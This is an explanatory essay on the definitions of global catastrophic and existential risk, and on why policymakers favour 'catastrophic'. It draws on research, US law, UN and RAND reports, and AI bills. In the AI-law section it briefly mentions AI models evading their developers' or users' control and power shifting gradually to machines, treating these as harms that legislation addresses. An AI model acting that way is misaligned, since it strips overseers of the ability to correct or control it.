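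*cost-effectiveness = (probability of global catastrophe without the action − probability with it) × severity ÷ cost*

If all global catastrophes are equally severe, only the probabilities and costs matter when one precaution is compared with another. Baum and Barrett acknowledge that severity actually varies.

In an invented example, two programmes cost the same. A vaccine programme cuts the chance of a pandemic that would kill 10% of humanity from 5% to 4%, and recovery from that pandemic is nearly certain. A weapons-control programme cuts the chance of extinction from 0.3% to 0.2%. If both catastrophes are treated as equally severe, the vaccine programme is ten times as cost-effective. If only people alive today count, the programmes are equally cost-effective, since each saves 8.3 million lives in expectation. If long-term losses are counted and the pandemic's expected loss is 1% of the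 loss from extinction (a w of 0.01 in Baum's notation), the weapons-control programme is ten times as cost-effective.

Researchers could use one term if they reported w for each catastrophe. But published estimates rarely include this ratio, and a reader who sees only a total for "global catastrophic risk" cannot work out how much of it is existential.

### Three relations between the terms

The most common formal view, which dates from 2008, is that existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) adopts a version of this view. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and "existential risk" to mean the part of catastrophic risk that threatens humanity's long-term potential.

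Other researchers treat the two categories as mutually exclusive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* defines catastrophic risks as those that allow eventual recovery and existential risks as those that do not.

Sundaram and Mani (2025) use both schemes in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council. Their introduction calls existential risks a subset of global catastrophic risks. Their working definition of global catastrophic risk, however, covers less severe events, which could kill at least 10% of humanity or change its future course, "but from which collapse is recoverable". That definition excludes extinction, because recovery must be possible. The inconsistency is easy to miss because both versions treat existential risks as more severe.

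Other writers use the terms as synonyms, usually without saying so. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appeared to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably in a 2023 article. A 2023 overview of AI dangers by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used both "catastrophic" and "existential" without defining the difference. Critics of the field also used the terms loosely. Swoboda and colleagues propose understanding existential risk mainly as extinction risk, since extinction dominates the debate about AI. That would make the term clearer but leave permanent tyranny and collapse without a name.

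The previous section's invented figures for nuclear war show how much the choice can matter: a 0.1% chance of direct extinction and a 5% chance of a survivable catastrophe, after which there is a 10% chance that the survivors never recover.

| Relation | Global catastrophic risk | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Existential is a subset | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| The two are separate | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| The two are synonyms | 5.1% or 0.6% | the same figure |

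Adding the two figures gives the total risk if the classes are separate, but it counts existential risk twice if that is a subset of global catastrophic risk. Using the terms as synonyms is the most hazardous, because two writers who agree on the facts could give figures for "catastrophic risk" that differ by a factor of more than eight. The subset scheme has a practical advantage over separate classes, because an analyst can estimate the chance of a global catastrophe without first deciding whether the survivors would recover.

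### How often each term appears in research

"Existential risk" appears in more academic publications than "global catastrophic risk," but its lead may be smaller than the raw counts suggest. Sundaram and Mani searched two large academic databases for each phrase in publications up to 2024.

| Database | "Existential risk" | "Global catastrophic risk" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scopus | 455 | 131 | 3.5 |
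| Web of Science | 244 | 76 | 3.2 |

They call the analysis crude. It covers only English-language academic literature, while much of the field's work appears in reports, online forums and informally circulated documents. People also use "existential risk" for threats to a company or an industry, so some of the results have nothing to do with humanity's future.

For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues ran a broader search in July 2024 using OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. They found 3,437 documents with either phrase in the title, abstract or, where available, full text, but did not report separate totals for the two terms. To find groups of related work, they linked documents that cited the same sources. They then dropped documents with few or no links, as well as groups that most of the team judged irrelevant, such as papers on existential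 risk in connection with a patient's illness. This left 1,105 documents. Output had grown from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, though these figures still include some false positives.

Jehn and colleagues note that "global catastrophic risk" is used almost exclusively by people who study the subject, so most of the false positives probably come from "existential risk". About 71% of the Scopus results for "existential risk" would have to be irrelevant for it to no longer have more relevant results than "global catastrophic risk". Jehn and colleagues discarded 68% of their documents, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because their search included full texts and they removed some papers only because they shared too few references with the rest. The databases therefore give weak evidence about which term specialists prefer.

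## Why do policymakers often prefer "catastrophic" to "existential"?

"Catastrophic" suits government work because officials can count deaths and damage but cannot observe whether a loss will be permanent. Disaster agencies already plan for catastrophes, and the case for preventing one can persuade voters who care little about the distant future. These reasons come mostly from researchers. Legislators seldom explain their wording, so we are partly guessing which reasons mattered to them. They still use "existential" too, and the main US statute on the subject defines both terms.

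### The 2022 Act and two official reports

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in December 2022. The U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The first definition is close to GCRI's description of its own subject, and the Senate bill's definition was even closer. It also covered events that would "destroy" civilization, according to ProPublica's summary of the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The final text omits that word, which probably changes little because destroying civilization would also harm it.

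The Act's definition of existential risk is much narrower than Bostrom's. A collapse that left survivors but no hope of recovery would be a global catastrophe under the Act, but not an existential one.

Congress also defined the combined phrase "global catastrophic and existential threats", and set a lower bar for it than for either term alone. A threat qualifies if it could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", even if the failure is not global. Read literally, the definition would include a long collapse of the American power grid.

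The Act told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to assess these risks over the next 30 years. Their departments turned to RAND, a research organization. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The RAND team found that researchers disagree even about what "extinction" means. Some apply it to any fall in population below 5,000, and others disagree about whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would still be human. Partly for this reason, the team counted damage to well-being and institutions as well as deaths.

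Willis and colleagues used the upper 2008 markers, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion, but only alongside other measures. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, yet nobody lists either as a global catastrophe. They infer that the markers are meant for new events with a sudden onset. That reading would exclude gradual harm from climate change, so they chose to include slow disasters too. This makes for a slightly awkward distinction, because slow harms count only if they are new.

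The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction published a briefing note on the same dangers. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, define global catastrophic risk as Sundaram and Mani's 2025 review does, by a recoverable loss of at least 10% of humanity or a recoverable change in its future course. Existential risks are those that could cause extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. The Act and the note therefore sort some outcomes differently:

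| Outcome | 2022 Act | UN briefing note |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | existential and global catastrophic | existential |
| Collapse without recovery | global catastrophic | existential |
| 10% of humanity dies, then full recovery | global catastrophic | global catastrophic |
| Permanent world tyranny with few deaths | probably global catastrophic | neither, unless it counts as collapse |

### Reasons for the preference

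Permanence is the hardest part of Bostrom's definition for officials to apply because, as Willis and colleagues point out, people might not know in advance whether a collapse would be permanent. Deaths and losses are easier to estimate, at least for natural hazards. The RAND assessment puts the chance of a supereruption at about one in 15,000 per year, or 0.2% over the Act's 30-year period. Calling a risk "catastrophic" avoids the question of permanence, but the chance of the event itself can still be hard to estimate. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%, and the RAND team found little evidence of any kind for estimating the risk from AI.

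"Catastrophic" is also an established term in emergency law. The 2022 Act defines a "catastrophic incident" by its casualties, damage, evacuations or disruption, and Congress had used very similar wording in 2006, when it reformed FEMA after Hurricane Katrina. Insurers use the word too, in "catastrophe models" and "catastrophe bonds". The UN note also uses methods from disaster planning. Stauffer and colleagues drew on 254 survey responses from experts and on published research to pick, from a standard list of 302 hazards, ten that could escalate to a global scale, including deadly pandemics and nuclear winter. They argue that definitions of existential and global catastrophic risk focus on the outcome, while planners need to know how a hazard grows and where it could be stopped.

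Shulman and Thornley make the most developed argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They maintain that governments should spend far more on prevention even if future generations do not matter at all. They credit Baum with a similar argument, made in a 2015 journal article, that near-term benefits alone justify most precautions.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, 500 times the upper 2008 marker. They propose a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion, and assume that it would lower the risk of such an event by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in the catastrophe. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for saving one life is $7 million,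 a figure based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years gives:

*0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million people × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $650 billion*

Shulman and Thornley round slightly differently and get a benefit of $646 billion, about 80% of which would go to Americans already alive. The programme would break even if it lowered the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points. The weak part of the argument is the assumption that it would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which they defend mainly by calling it a low bar.

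They also explain why arguments about the far future would be a poor basis for public policy. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in extinction risk, and voters would not accept that. Willis and colleagues quote the political scientist Joseph Nye's objection to a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". They designed their assessment to be acceptable to people with different ethical views.

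This is a good argument for cost-benefit analysis, but a weaker one for using the word "catastrophic". Extinction would also kill everyone now alive, so the same calculation works for existential risk. Concern about extinction doesn't require longtermism either. Someone might think it terrible for one generation to end what all earlier ones built.

Finally, "existential" strikes some people as speculative. The RAND team cites a *Nature* editorial that compared talk of extinction from AI to a magician's sleight of hand. It also cites the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who contrasts "hypothetical existential harms" with the damage AI already does. Both criticisms are of the attention extreme scenarios receive, so a change of label might not answer them. The complaint that people hear "existential" as "extinction" has better support, because Congress defined the term that way.

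### Tests on the public

Rethink Priorities, a research group, ran three pilot studies of how people respond to terms from effective altruism and related fields. In one, about 2,100 US adults rated a set of ideas. Roughly a third saw only the term, a third only a description and a third both. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did relatively well when shown without a description, just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving". "Existential security" did relatively poorly and "longtermism" did worst. "Existential risk reduction", which had the same description as "global catastrophic risk reduction", beat "longtermism". The headline findings don't include a comparison of the two risk reduction terms, although some earlier message testing on the public favoured the catastrophic label.

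In a study of about 1,200 UK adults, "global catastrophic risk reduction" was among the best-liked items, level with AI safety and pandemic preparedness, but none of the other items used the word "existential". A third study, of about 1,400 US adults, varied the descriptions of causes and found that respondents liked pandemic preparedness about equally whether or not the description mentioned a threat of "the destruction of humanity". Rethink Priorities warns that these samples can reveal only fairly large differences.

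Other research has tested the idea of extinction instead of the word. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports message tests with 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. The paper gives little support to "catastrophic" either, since it recommends talking about nearer, more personal harms.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's comparison to 2,507 people, who were members of the British and US public and British students. Participants compared a world with no catastrophe, one in which 80% of people die and one in which everyone dies. Most ranked extinction as the worst, but only about a quarter of those given the plain version thought the difference between 80% and 100% dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe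 and 80% dying. The share rose to about three quarters when the researchers added that humanity would otherwise go on to a utopian future. Most people seem to respond to the deaths and think little about the lost future unless someone describes it. If so, a politician who says "catastrophic" loses less public concern than Parfit's argument would suggest.

All of these participants were ordinary citizens or students. No published experiment appears to have tested legislators or officials, so the claim that "catastrophic" works better with them rests on impressions and on the texts policymakers produce.

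### "Catastrophic" in AI law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a far lower threshold than any research definition. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

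New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act largely into line with California's law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that all current US bills on advanced AI set thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage.

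The AI company Anthropic wants a similar federal standard. In June, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with SB 53, and in October Politico obtained a draft bill the company had shown to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge, and that no other agency could stop a model.

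Critics thought the threshold was too high. TechSpot joked that killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem", and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported complaints that the proposal would let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. Yet the same threshold is tiny beside those that researchers use:

| Research threshold | Deaths | Multiple of 50 | Damage | Multiple of $1 billion |
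|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, lower marker | 10,000 | 200 | $10 billion | 10 |
| 2008, upper marker | 10 million | 200,000 | $10 trillion | 10,000 |
| 10% of humanity | 830 million | 16.6 million | none | n/a |
| Shulman and Thornley | 5 billion | 100 million | none | n/a |

The true gap in deaths is wider, because serious injuries count towards the 50, so an incident could qualify without killing anyone. The gap in damage is smaller because the AI laws imply a much higher dollar value per casualty. They equate 50 casualties with $1 billion, or $20 million each, whereas the 2008 markers imply $1 million per death. New York's original figures implied $10 million, close to the Department of Transportation's main value of $11.8 million for a life.

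Lawmakers have good reasons to set the legal threshold low. A model that could help someone release a virus that killed 51 people might equally help with one that killed millions, and the death toll would depend on the pathogen and on luck. A regulator who had to show that 10 million people might die would need evidence that rarely exists beforehand. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so a false alarm burdens them fairly little. Blocking a product burdens them much more, which may be why Anthropic's draft also requires an imminent danger and a judge's approval.

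Lowering the harm threshold in a law can make it tougher on developers or protect them more, depending on whether the law imposes liability above the threshold or removes it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposes a model law that would make developers strictly liable for harm that reached 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. An Illinois bill backed by OpenAI would instead shield developers from liability for 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Fortune (2026).

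### What the preference costs

Definitions based on casualties and damage can miss permanent harms that kill few people. SB 53 requires a single incident and Anthropic's draft requires an imminent one, so neither would easily cover a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Legislators could fill such gaps without using the word "existential". According to CSIS, European Union rules also cover societal risks from AI, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

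Prevention may also get less attention than response. After the assessment and the report to Congress, the 2022 Act next requires a strategy for looking after civilians affected by "catastrophic incidents", with plans for basic necessities, relief and public readiness. Those sections don't require anyone to make a catastrophe less likely. Relief plans would save lives after a pandemic or a limited nuclear war, and might help civilization recover, but after extinction there would be nobody left to help. Stauffer and colleagues complain more generally that crisis planning and funding tend to be reactive, and cite the slow response to the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, which killed more than 11,000 people.

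The word probably does not cause this emphasis. Congress gave the job to a disaster agency, which would probably have planned for relief under any title. The RAND assessment lists ways to reduce the likelihood of every hazard it covers except supervolcanoes, and Shulman and Thornley's programme consists almost entirely of prevention.

Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test would still neglect some measures that matter mainly to the long-term future, especially refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization. They think governments should fund these to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them. Apart from these measures, they expect a policy based on present lives to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one.

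### Where officials and campaigners say "existential"

Many public figures use stronger words, such as "extinction" and "existential", when they want attention. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority. The UN briefing note quotes António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, as writing that some global risks "are even existential". The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* welcomed the Senate's bill on *catastrophic* risk.

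Officials often use "existential" more loosely than researchers do. The RAND assessment mentions that Lloyd Austin, then US Secretary of Defense, had called climate change existential, although the assessment itself found that 2°C of warming would be catastrophic locally and regionally but not globally. It also quotes Kamala Harris, then vice president, on present harms from AI that "to many people also feel existential". Harris meant threats to individual lives and livelihoods, not to the future of the species.

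The stronger language continued in 2026. TechSpot reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could end the human race. Semafor reported that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Such a measure is easier to defend by citing extinction than by citing 50 casualties. Anthropic used both kinds of language in the same month. Its draft bill set a threshold that a judge could apply, while its preliminary prospectus, a document in which companies have strong reason to disclose worst-case risks, warned investors that AI might end humanity.
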